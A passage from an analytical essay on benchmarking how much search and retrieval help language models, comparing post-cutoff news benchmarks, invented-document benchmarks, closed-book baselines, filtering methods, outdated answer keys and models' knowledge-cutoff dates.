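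Zhang and colleagues split their questions by the date of the event. In the first release, more than 600 questions about events from May to September 2025 form a training set for search agents, and 170 about October form a validation set. The test set has 340 questions about November and December, the months least likely to be in a model's training data. One of the researchers accepted or rejected test questions, without editing them, until 200 had passed. The researcher rejected about 15% of the questions reviewed, all of which had already passed the automatic checks. An outside researcher judged 100 of the same questions and agreed with 92% of the decisions.

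### Why models score higher on FreshQA

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models without internet access on these 200 questions, the latest version of FreshQA, and SealQA-Hard. SealQA-Hard is a 254-question subset of SealQA, a 2025 benchmark that also has fixed questions with changing answers. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | FreshQA, all | FreshQA, fast-changing | SealQA-Hard, all | SealQA-Hard, fast-changing | LiveNewsBench |
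|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 46.8% | 46.5% | 31.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 47.4% | 31.9% | 28.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 42.9% | 23.2% | 20.3% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 10.9% | 14.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA and 20.5% on LiveNewsBench, and FreshQA's mix of questions explains about half of the difference. Only 154 of FreshQA's 600 questions are fast-changing. The model got 46.8% of those right and about 84% of the other 446. Many of the 446 have had the same answer for years, and any recent model could have learned in training that a premise about a 2022 tournament is false. Counting only the fast-changing questions would reduce the 53.8-point gap by 27.5 points.

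Zhang and colleagues don't score false-premise and slow-changing questions separately, so how much each type contributes is uncertain. However, Gemini 3 Pro missed only about 72 of the 446 questions. If false-premise questions still make up a quarter of FreshQA, it answered at least a third of them correctly, even if all its misses were of that type.

The other 26 points are harder to explain. "Fast-changing" describes how often an answer tends to change, so the latest change may still have come before the cutoff. Some answers may also be right by luck, as with *Succession*. The fast-changing subset of SealQA-Hard has only 64 questions, so chance could explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points higher on it than on LiveNewsBench. Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly better on LiveNewsBench.

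The low scores on LiveNewsBench could also be due to the difficulty of the questions. The pipeline calls for very challenging questions that combine several articles, which would be hard to answer from memory even if the facts were old. The scores therefore don't show by themselves that the models failed because the facts were new. A stronger test would ask the same models questions from the same pipeline about older events, as *LiveSearchBench* did with its two batches.

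### What search adds on LiveNewsBench

For the retrieval condition, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five searches and five page visits per question. The last column of the table shows the normalised gain, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 74.5 | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.0% | 83.0% | 71.0 | 81% |
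| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 69.0 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 52.5 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 72.5% | 58.5 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 40.0 | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | 46.0 | 48% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 34.0 | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 17.0 | 19% |

Supporters of new questions hope for this pattern. The closed-book scores span only 18 points and the scores with search span 57.5, so most of the variation in the gain comes from the scores with search.

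The gain still depends on much besides the model's ability to search. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to call the search tool in the correct format on 44% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 0.5%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.0% with a limit of three searches, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven, so its score did not always rise with the limit. GPT-5.2 reached 90% with OpenAI's own search system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's. Even when a model cannot have learned the answers, the gain measures that model in one search setup, and the setup can matter more than the model.

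Models can also answer some questions correctly without having learned the answers. When Zhang and colleagues read the leading models' correct closed-book answers, they found that some came from reasoning. One question asks which US agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock that allegedly served drug smugglers. Many of the models, including GPT-5.2, answered that it was the CIA, which they could infer from the agency's long history of covert operations abroad without any news of the strike. The rules tell checkers to reject questions that people can guess from prior knowledge, but they accepted this one.

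(The question dates the strike to September 2025, although the test set covers events that Wikipedia lists under November and December. Either the question contains an error or Wikipedia listed the event late. In the second case, the listing date would be a poor guide to when the fact became public.)

Good guessing reduces the gain from search, just as good memory does. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-4.1 with search, but its gain was six points smaller because it got more answers right without search. Gemini 3 Pro likewise scored higher with search than the much smaller Qwen3 8B but gained less. So even when models can't recall the answers, ranking them by gain can place a model lower because it reasons well.

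### New articles about old facts

A newly written question can still have an old answer, as some in MultiHop-RAG do. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection against benchmarks that simply collect new material. Publishers reprint exam questions and programming problems, for example, and nobody checks whether the knowledge in a newly collected question is new.

Even a benchmark made from daily news can include questions whose answers a model could have learned in training. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 to write five multiple-choice questions about each article from the past 24 hours, with instructions to use facts that only a reader of the article would know. Yet one sample question from February 2025 asks in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. The operation took place in 1957, and news coverage of the Pope's illness had mentioned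 it again.

Li and colleagues asked four doctoral students to judge 200 questions from July 2025. The students passed 92% of the questions on clarity alone, but 66% when they also considered whether the answer was new. The second figure is rough, because one student marked 4 of 60 questions as old and another marked 26 of 60, and the students seldom agreed on which ones. The failures are easy to understand, because the automatic check after the writing step looks for vague names, unclear dates and references to "the article", but doesn't test whether the fact is new.

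Old facts can't account for the whole closed-book score on OKBench. GPT-4o got 60% of the questions from 22 March 2025 right without any article, compared with 25% for blind guessing. If 24% of the questions were about old facts, the rate the students found in July, and GPT-4o knew all of them, it would still have answered about 47% of the rest correctly. Li and colleagues point out that many news stories run for months, so a model may know enough background to rule out some of the options.

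### How AntiLeakBench dates a fact

Wu and colleagues check that a fact is new using Wikidata, where volunteers can record when a claim began and ended. Their program collects all claims with the same subject and relation, such as the teams a footballer has played for, and sorts them by start date. If the latest claim began after the model's cutoff and names a different object from the one before, the program treats it as new. It then looks for a version of the relevant Wikipedia page from after the start date and checks that the summary mentions both the subject and the new object. A template turns the claim into a question.

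For harder questions, the program adds further claims to the chain. One such question is where the team that the footballer Kevin Luckassen plays for has its headquarters. The answer is Arad, in Romania, because he had joined UTA Arad. The club's location is old information, but it only helps a model that has learned about the transfer.

This avoids *LiveSearchBench*'s problem with late entries. If a volunteer adds an old transfer years later, the entry still has its old start date, so the program leaves it out.

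The start date of a claim is still not the fact date. The conference version, *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the method with Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami and gives 15 July 2023 as the start date, but Messi had announced the move in early June. A model with a cutoff at the end of June could have learned the answer, yet the program would classify the question as new. Elections and appointments raise the same difficulty, since people usually learn who will hold an office before the term begins. Requiring the start date to fall several months after the cutoff would solve most such cases.

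Longer chains can also make an answer easy to guess, even when the model cannot have learned the facts behind it. One sample question asks for the citizenship of the head coach of an American football player's team. A model can answer "United States" without knowing the team, the coach or the year.

Wu and colleagues call their questions "strictly contamination-free", but they did not test this directly. Three graduate students checked 200 questions and found more than 96% of the answers accurate and more than 97% of the documents sufficient, but they were not asked whether the facts were new. The experiments also always include the document, so there is no closed-book score to show how many questions the models could answer without it.

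Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on questions about facts from two periods, one in 2022 and one from May 2023 to August 2024. When given the right document, most models did worse on facts from after their cutoffs. Vicuna-7B's accuracy began to fall around its cutoff of September 2022, and GPT-4o-mini's held steady until October 2023 and then declined. Some models' accuracy began to fall before their cutoffs, and three of the 12 cutoffs are estimates.

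In AntiLeakBench's multiple-choice version, one of the four options was the outdated answer. Over the second period, the share of questions on which Mistral Nemo chose the correct answer fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while the share on which it chose the outdated one rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. EvoWiki's evolved facts also led models to give outdated answers. Every question in AntiLeakBench's simplest format asks about a fact that has changed, so the benchmark probably understates how much a document helps with entirely new facts.

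### NeoQA: news from an invented world

Both problems disappear if the events are invented. An invented event cannot have been announced in advance, and training data from before the benchmark cannot contain it. Glockner and colleagues built NeoQA on this idea. GPT-4o wrote its 15 timelines, each consisting of ten connected news events.

For each event, GPT-4o produced a date, an outline of 20 to 30 sentences and a list of the people, places and organisations involved. A program compared the names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. GPT-4o might still have retold a real scandal with new names, so after each event it proposed several incompatible continuations and the program picked one at random. GPT-4o then wrote news articles about each event in four styles, from objective to sensational.

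One timeline involves a scandal over a company's suppliers. A question asks what the writer of an investigative piece known by the hashtag #SourcingScandal doubted about an ethical certification programme. A model needs two articles to answer it, one that names the writer as Selvia Renek and another that reports Renek's doubt that the programme was robust enough. Other questions ask how many days passed between two events.

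Glockner and colleagues know where each fact appears in the articles, so they can remove one. The correct response is then that the question has no answer. When models got questions without the linking fact (here, the author's name) wrong, they usually answered as if nothing were missing. With real news, a researcher couldn't tell whether the model had taken a shortcut or supplied the missing fact from memory.

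With the articles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of a sample of the linking questions and 84% of the questions about elapsed time. Without them, and with four options to choose from, it scored 24.4% on elapsed time, almost exactly what blind guessing would give. On the linking questions, however, it scored 53.6%. (The test with articles offered seven options, including "unanswerable", so the difference between the two scores isn't a proper retrieval gain.)

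The 53.6% score shows that making up the facts does not guarantee a low closed-book score, at least in a multiple-choice test. The facts existed nowhere outside the benchmark, yet the model scored more than twice what would be expected from chance. Glockner and colleagues looked for clues in the questions and found no obvious ones. They suspect that a language model assigns higher probability to the correct options because another language model wrote them.

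### RepLiQA: invented documents by human writers

For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid between 80 and 90 writers to invent 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each on 17 topics, including local news, company policies and folklore. Other workers wrote five questions for each document after seeing only a summary, so about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the text. A third group wrote the answers.

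The researchers measured recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. They ran six models with and without the document, and did the same with TriviaQA for comparison.

| Model | RepLiQA, no document | RepLiQA, with document | TriviaQA, no document | TriviaQA, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 60.9% | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.7% | 59.0% | 82.9% | 81.0% |
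| Llama 3 70B | 16.8% | 56.4% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.4% | 54.8% | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Mistral Large | 26.5% | 72.3% | 88.1% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

On TriviaQA, providing the document lowered the scores of half the models and added at most ten points. On RepLiQA, it added between 24 and 52 points. These gains are approximate because Monteiro and colleagues limit the no-document scores to questions with an answer in the text and don't say whether they did the same for the scores with the document, but the contrast is so large that this hardly matters. GPT-4o was among the models whose scores fell on TriviaQA, so testing it only on that benchmark would suggest that documents make it worse.

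GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.7% without a document mostly because its answers were long, and a long answer is more likely to include some of the right words. On F1, which also penalises extra words, it scored 11.8% and GPT-4o scored 10.1%. Some correct answers came from general knowledge. Asked what a fictional Dr Moreno had said about lack of sleep, GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned depression and anxiety, which matched the document. Another question was what the banshee is an omen of, and the answer, death, comes from real folklore.

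Monteiro and colleagues accept that language models may have written some of the text in the documents, although the instructions prohibited their use. A few documents end with leftover text, such as a note that the conclusion was omitted "as per the instructions given". If Glockner and colleagues are right about NeoQA, model-written text could make the answers easier to guess.

### The price of invention

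Invented facts can't test live web search, because no website reports them. Researchers can add documents reporting these facts to a fixed collection for the model to search, but the collection won't contain the competing reports, outdated pages and unreliable sites that a real search returns. NeoQA leaves out the search step and gives the model a chosen set of articles, so its scores measure reading, which is only part of what a search agent does.

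Models may also process text differently when the facts are invented. A model that reads about a real election has usually learned about the country, the parties and some of the candidates in training. This can help it choose search terms and interpret a passage, but it can also mislead, as when Mistral Nemo preferred the outdated option. Glockner and colleagues deliberately removed both effects, so their results are a good guide to how a model handles a company's private documents about people who weren't in its training data, but a weaker guide to how well it answers questions about this week's news.

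RepLiQA's comparison with TriviaQA has a similar limit. Monteiro and colleagues see the lower scores on RepLiQA as a sign that models rely on memory more than on the text they read. The no-document scores show that memory does help on TriviaQA. But TriviaQA's answers are typically short names, while many of RepLiQA's are full sentences, which are harder to reproduce word for word. Some of the difference in scores would probably remain even for a model with no memory of either set.

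### Keeping the questions new

News questions stop being new to models once training data covers the events they ask about, as happened with MultiHop-RAG. Claude Fable 5's training data runs past the events in the first LiveNewsBench test set. When Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on RealTime QA, it already did better from memory on older quizzes than on newer ones.

Invented material remains usable as a test for longer because newspapers don't repeat it. It stops being usable only when the documents themselves get into training data. Monteiro and colleagues tried to delay this by dividing RepLiQA into five parts and releasing them on a schedule.

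| Part of RepLiQA | Release date |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June 2024 |
| 1 | 9 December 2024 |
| 2 | 10 February 2025 |
| 3 | 14 April 2025 |
| 4 | 9 June 2025 |

A model whose training data ended in January 2025 could have seen the first two parts but not the other three. All five parts have now been released, well before the cutoffs of the newest models. Keeping the files private would only partly help, because researchers have to send the questions to a company's servers to test its models. Monteiro and colleagues treated part 0 as possibly leaked once they had sent it to such servers in May 2024. By the same standard, OpenAI has had NeoQA from the beginning, because GPT-4o wrote it. NeoQA's encryption only protects against accidental collection from the web.

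Benchmarks about real events need a steady supply of new questions, and their makers have chosen very different schedules.

| Benchmark | What each update brings | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA | New quiz questions | Weekly |
| FreshQA | New answers to the same questions | Weekly, according to Li and colleagues |
| LiveNewsBench | New questions and answers | Quarterly |
| AntiLeakBench | New questions from the latest copy of Wikidata | Whenever someone runs the program |
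| OKBench | About 2,000 new questions from the past day's news | Whenever someone runs the program |

Benchmark updates that depend on people are hard to keep on schedule. Wu and colleagues noted in 2024 that RealTime QA had barely been updated recently. It was also small. Li and colleagues counted about 30 questions a week, and Zhang and colleagues counted about ten per release. FreshQA's regular updates keep its answers correct but do little to reduce overlap, because an unchanged answer gets older every week. Zhang and colleagues commit to adding new human-checked questions for at least two years, depending on interest.

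Quarterly benchmark releases are often frequent enough to test a new model once. GPT-6.2 Astra came out six months after its training data ended. If a LiveNewsBench release from shortly before the model came out had test questions about the previous two months, all of them would cover events too recent to be in its training data. But researchers usually reuse the same release of a popular benchmark for the next model, whose training data may include those events.

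Li and colleagues designed OKBench so that anyone can run the program and have a new test the same day, without waiting for a release. Writing the 2,350 questions for 22 March 2025 cost $2.48 and checking them cost $1.73. Together, that is less than a fifth of a cent per question, compared with about 63 cents for LiveNewsBench, whose first release cost an estimated $700.

OKBench's cheaper questions are also less demanding than LiveNewsBench's. Given the right article, nearly all the models with at least three billion parameters scored above 90% on OKBench. Finding the article is easy too, because the questions repeat its names and dates. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.9% without any articles and 93.5% with the top three results of a simple keyword search over one day's news. On LiveNewsBench, a single search was often not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.5% when it could search once and 82.0%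 when it could search five times. OKBench can show that a model needs documents for new facts, but it is less useful for comparing search agents.

Glockner and colleagues point out that frequent replacement makes scores harder to compare. A score on this month's questions isn't directly comparable with a score on last year's, because the questions may be easier or harder. Researchers can rerun older models on the new set if those models are still available. If everyone generates a private test, even scores from the same week may not be comparable.

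To deal with this, Li and colleagues give every OKBench set a signature that records the model that generated it, the settings, the time and a random code. They ask researchers to report the signature and share the questions so that others can repeat the test. But a shared set ages like any other collection of news questions. The facts in the 22 March 2025 set had been public for almost 14 months when GPT-6.2 Astra's training data ended.

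## The case for keeping existing questions and measuring what the model already knows

Questions about new facts show how much search helps a model that lacks the answer. But a chatbot with search can often answer from its training alone, because many of the things people ask it have been public for years. A company deciding whether search is worth its cost needs to measure the gain on its own users' mix of questions, including those the model could answer without search. In the earlier worked example, that gain is 31 points rather than 55.

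Fixed question sets also make it easier to compare models from different years than sets that are frequently replaced. On TriviaQA, for example, closed-book accuracy rose from about 50% for the largest T5 to about 83% for strong models five years later. Post-cutoff questions are also scarcest for the newest models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that a shared test has to postdate the cutoff of every model compared, so adding one recent model can rule out most of the available questions.

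On this view, researchers should keep the questions, measure the overlap question by question and report it.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

The most direct method is to run the model closed-book several times and label each question known or unknown by how often the model answers it correctly. Researchers then run the same questions with retrieval and report the gain for each group. The gain on unknown questions estimates r₀ − g from the gain formula, while the results on known questions show how often retrieved documents lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

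Pandey reported small models' results separately for questions each model already knew and questions it didn't. Even when the first passage contained the answer, Qwen2.5-7B got only 14.6% of its unknown questions right and got 41.6% of its known ones wrong. An overall score would have shown only a small gain and hidden both problems.

Whether a model appears to know an answer depends on how researchers ask. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models recall more facts when they reason before answering, including facts they miss without reasoning even over many attempts. If a model may reason at length with documents but has to answer immediately without them, researchers will credit search with gains that came from reasoning. Both conditions therefore need the same reasoning settings. Even then, sorting questions into known and unknown doesn't show how memory guides a search. Studying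 that requires tests that block access to the evidence.

The set of unknown questions also differs from model to model. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies models that give outdated answers despite having the current fact, had this problem with a benchmark of 8,746 items. Its filter keeps an item only if the model assigns the correct answer a high enough probability, so the remaining subset is different for each model. The paper always reports results before and after filtering together, and treats the size of the subset as a rough measure of what the model knows.

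The same precaution makes sense for retrieval gain. A newer model has usually learned the more familiar facts, so the questions it doesn't know tend to be harder than those an older model doesn't know. It could search better and still gain less from retrieval. Researchers can compare both models on the questions that neither knows, but that set may be small. Small sets are also a problem when evaluating a single model. The smallest model in Pandey's study knew the answers to only 11 questions in the main analysis, far too few to measure how often documents mislead it.

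### Why one run should not both sort and score

Pandey used a single closed-book run for both sorting and scoring, which exaggerates the gain on unknown questions whenever the model's answers vary by chance.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly 50% of the time from memory and 80% of the time with retrieval. The true gain from retrieval is 30 percentage points on every question. If we sort the questions by a single closed-book run, about 50 will count as known and 50 as unknown, purely by chance.

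| | Filed as known | Filed as unknown | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy, sorting run | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Closed-book accuracy, fresh run | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain measured from the sorting run | −20 | 80 | 30 |
| Gain measured from the fresh run | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Using the sorting run as the baseline makes retrieval falsely appear to add 80 points on questions the model can't answer closed-book and to lower accuracy on those it can. The mistake is easy to miss because the overall gain is correct.

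A second closed-book run corrects the baseline. Luck in the sorting run does not affect the second run, so the model gets about half of each group right and the gain is 30 points in both. The labels are still arbitrary, because the two groups contain the same kind of question. More sorting runs improve the labels. If "unknown" means wrong in all five runs, a question that the model gets right half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of being labeled unknown. A question that it gets right a fifth of the time still has about a 1 in 3 chance. Researchers therefore need the fresh baseline however many sorting runs they do.

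Adding documents changes the prompt, and that alone can make a borderline answer right or wrong, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered 8% of unknown questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, but it might have answered some of these correctly without documents if the prompt had been slightly different. Rewording the question between closed-book runs is one way to check.

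The same kind of selection error affects other tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) accepted short-answer questions only if all the leading models its makers tried had failed to answer them correctly. It warns that models still get some of these questions right when retested, partly because their answers vary between runs. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent problem on leaderboards, where the top model's rank often reflects luck as well as ability. The study ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points.

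### Removing questions that a panel can answer

Benchmark makers can ask a panel of models to answer the questions unaided and remove those most of the panel gets right, instead of sorting questions separately for each model.

*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests how well AI systems reason over long case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. To find questions that models could answer without the files, the researchers gave all 1,604 questions alone to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could decline to answer. They removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

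The case files are invented, so the models can't have remembered the answers. The flagged questions were guessable, and some of the correct guesses were probably luck. If three models guess blindly and independently among six options, at least two will be right about 7% of the time. Chance alone would therefore flag about 29 of RECON's 392 questions with six options and one correct answer.

Moharir and colleagues report a closed-book accuracy of 5.7% on the remaining questions, but call such scores "a downward-biased floor by construction". The benchmark had already dropped 190 questions because at least two of the same three models answered them correctly. On average, then, the models answered at least two-thirds of these correctly. If they also got 5.7% of the rest right, their average closed-book accuracy on the full benchmark was about 13% or higher. Subtracting 5.7% from a score with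 the case files would overstate what the files add for these models.

*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) keeps and labels questions that models can answer from memory. It has 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, each based on a fact from a named source. During writing, Claude models tried all but the hardest questions without the source, and Khudov capped the share they could answer, first at 25% and later at 50%. A panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini models then checked the finished questions. The 1,601 questions it flagged as answerable from memory form a separate slice, so anyone can report results with or without them.

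Khudov raised the cap because the panel and a human reviewer disagreed about which questions could be answered without the source. On a sample of 50 questions, the panel rated about 83% as answerable, while the human could answer about 12%, and their agreement was no better than chance. Khudov concludes that the models overstate how much leaks. But a model may know more about wine than the reviewer, and a closed-book baseline measures what the model knows. The 12% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably counts only answers the reviewer was sure of.

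### How filters favour some models and some facts

A filter removes the questions that its panel of models can answer, but the next model may be able to answer different ones. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this with 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exams for judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answer options without the question, eight times per item with the options in random order, and removed every item that Haiku got right at least five times.

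On the 8,128 items left, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the filter had removed the items on which its choices were best. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without seeing the questions. After correcting for each model's tendency to favour certain positions, Ovcharov found that 14 of 18 other models stayed within about three points of chance. The filter therefore worked for most models but failed for some of the strongest. This test hid the questions rather than the documents, but a panel filter probably has the same weakness, because as models improve they will be able to answer more of the questions that an older panel missed.

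Filtering can also penalise the models used to do it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compared model rankings before and after filtering. Most models fell several places when the filter used the pretrained model they were built on. RECON used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in its filtering panel, then compared them on the remaining questions with models such as Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.3. Questions that these other models could answer by a lucky guess were more likely to survive the filter. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) therefore asks what a dataset has left out of its intended subject, and whether the omission changes the comparison.

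Removing the flagged questions is most likely to remove familiar facts. All 16 model configurations in Khudov's tests did better on the questions the panel had flagged than on the rest, by an average of 32.6 points and at least 26. They included models from DeepSeek and Mistral, which were not on the panel. The remaining questions were harder for every model tested, probably in part because they concern more obscure facts.

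Obscure facts are harder to find as well as to remember. Pandey also prepared 500 questions about little-known subjects, but none of the search methods found a passage that answered any of them in a collection holding only about 2% of English Wikipedia. A small gain on a heavily filtered benchmark may therefore reflect missing documents, even if the model would have used them well.

### Telling the model to ignore what it learned later

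A prompt can tell the model to answer as if its training data had ended earlier. If this worked, researchers could use any existing question and choose the cutoff themselves.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, built three sets of questions to test whether a prompt can make a model answer as if its knowledge ended earlier. The factual set asks about things that have changed, such as whether people in India can use TikTok, which the country banned in 2020. The semantic set asks for the earlier meaning of a word, such as the sound of a clock for "TikTok". The counterfactual set asks about events that later developments altered. With a 2018 cutoff, for example, the model should date the Tokyo Olympics to 2020, as planned, because it would not know about the pandemic that delayed them. Three models succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0%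 of the semantic ones, but on only 19.2% of the counterfactual ones.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on this with recall-based prompting. Before answering, the model writes a sentence stating its cutoff, then another about relevant events before that date, with their years. They added a fourth set of 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth, and kept only events that the model could date correctly. They asked the model whether each event ever occurred, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before it.

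The table shows success rates with the basic instruction, then with recall-based prompting.

| Test set | Size | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | 64.7% → 74.3% | 80.7% → 78.8% | 68.1% → 80.3% |
| Semantic | 303 | 66.8% → 71.1% | 66.6% → 68.3% | 68.5% → 68.8% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | 50.5% → 66.4% | 61.6% → 70.2% | 39.0% → 58.6% |
| Historical events | 900 | – | – | 72.0% → 89.5% |

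(For the factual and counterfactual sets, Asai and colleagues left out questions that any of the models got wrong without a cutoff instruction.)

Recall-based prompting helped most on the counterfactual questions, but the models still failed on about a third of them. The 89.5% on historical events overstates how well the prompting worked, because the correct answer is "no" under every cutoff in that test, and a model that denied every event would score 100%. A fairer test would include events from before the cutoff, which the model should still remember.

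Success rates also depend heavily on the format. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o avoided the real outcome on 14.4% of the counterfactual questions in Gao and colleagues' test, which offered two options, and on 56.7% in Asai and colleagues' test, which offered four and used fewer of the questions.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* comes closer to a real evaluation. Li and colleagues gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' real cutoffs and some after. Without the instruction, the models forecast the earlier events much more accurately, as expected if they remembered the outcomes. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap overall, ranging from 91% on business questions to 33% on politics, perhaps because the models had read so much about major political events.

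Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Models trained to reason did not mention later events in 98.8% of the explanations they wrote under the instruction, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models. Asai and colleagues likewise say that their prompts can reduce leakage but can't guarantee real forgetting.

Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would not provide a proper baseline. In the worked example, it would score 5% without retrieval instead of 43%. With retrieval and no such instruction, it would still score 74%, because it could again use answers learned in training. The measured gain would be 69 points, compared with the 55 that retrieval adds on questions whose answers the model didn't learn in training. Researchers could give the instruction in both conditions, but the model would then have to ignore what it learned in training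 about an event while relying on a document about the same event.

### Outdated answer keys

The answers to old questions can also be out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark whose answer key lists China as the world's most populous country. A model that correctly answers India gets no credit. Such benchmarks remain popular, with Natural Questions and TruthfulQA (a set of questions about common misconceptions) each receiving more than 1,000 citations in 2024.

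Jiang and colleagues picked out the questions in five benchmarks whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers, and compared them with the answer keys and with the responses of eight models. They defined three measures:

- The dataset drift score is the share of these questions whose key differs from the current answer.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share on which a model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong.
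- The temporal alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the key.

| Benchmark | Released | Drift score, July 2025 | Misleading rate, Llama 2 7B | Misleading rate, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 10.3% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 11.3% | 23.1% |
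| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 15.2% | 22.1% |

The alignment gap was positive in 70% of model-benchmark pairs, so the models' answers usually matched current facts better than they matched the answer key. On every benchmark, outdated keys also caused more correct answers to be marked wrong for the newer GPT-4o mini than for Llama 2.

These percentages cover only the questions whose answers can change, and they are probably too high. In a manual check, the search process had found the right answer about 90% of the time, so some of the apparent drift is error. It is hard to believe that 64% of BoolQ's answers had flipped in six years, because its questions are yes-or-no and even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. GPT-4o mini's rates are also doubtful. On Natural Questions, they imply that it gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key.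 But GPT-4o mini had also extracted many of the "current" answers from the search results, so the rates may partly measure its agreement with its own output.

Even a smaller number of outdated keys can distort retrieval gain, because live search tends to find the current answer while the model's memory often holds the old one. For example, on 100 questions with outdated keys, a model without search might give the old answer to 60 and score 60%. With search, it might give the current answer to 80 and the old one to 10, and score 10%. The measured retrieval gain would be −50 points, even though the model answers most of the questions correctly with search.

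The problem is smaller when the documents are as old as the answer key. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with the current answers when it was given the passages, but 2.7 points less often without them. A fixed collection from the benchmark's own period therefore gives a more consistent test than live search, though it marks outdated answers as correct.

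Updating the answer key, as FreshQA does, gives credit for current answers, but a score from 2026 and one from 2020 are then graded against different answers. Adding a date to each question, such as "as of July 2019", keeps the old key valid but changes the task, because a search agent then has to find what was true on that date and ignore newer pages.

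## Where a model's knowledge ends

Researchers need to know when a model's training data ends, whether they write new questions or keep old ones. Most rely on the stated cutoff. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish this date to tell users when answers may become unreliable. It doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A model may have little knowledge of the last months before its stated cutoff and some knowledge of the months after it.

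### Several dates for one model

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what developers had published about ten models and found three kinds of date: a general knowledge cutoff, a date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable, and the date the training data ends. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that the model's knowledge of some subjects stops in January 2025. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but its summary of the training content allows for some data collected as late as 6 August. Li and colleagues found no published cutoff for four Qwen models.

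The dates differ partly because training happens in stages. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining on a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. Paleka and colleagues note that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, so later training can add a few newer facts.

For a closed-book baseline, the date that matters most is when the developer finished collecting data for all stages of training. A question is certain to be new to the model only if its answer became public after that date.

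### Old copies of web pages

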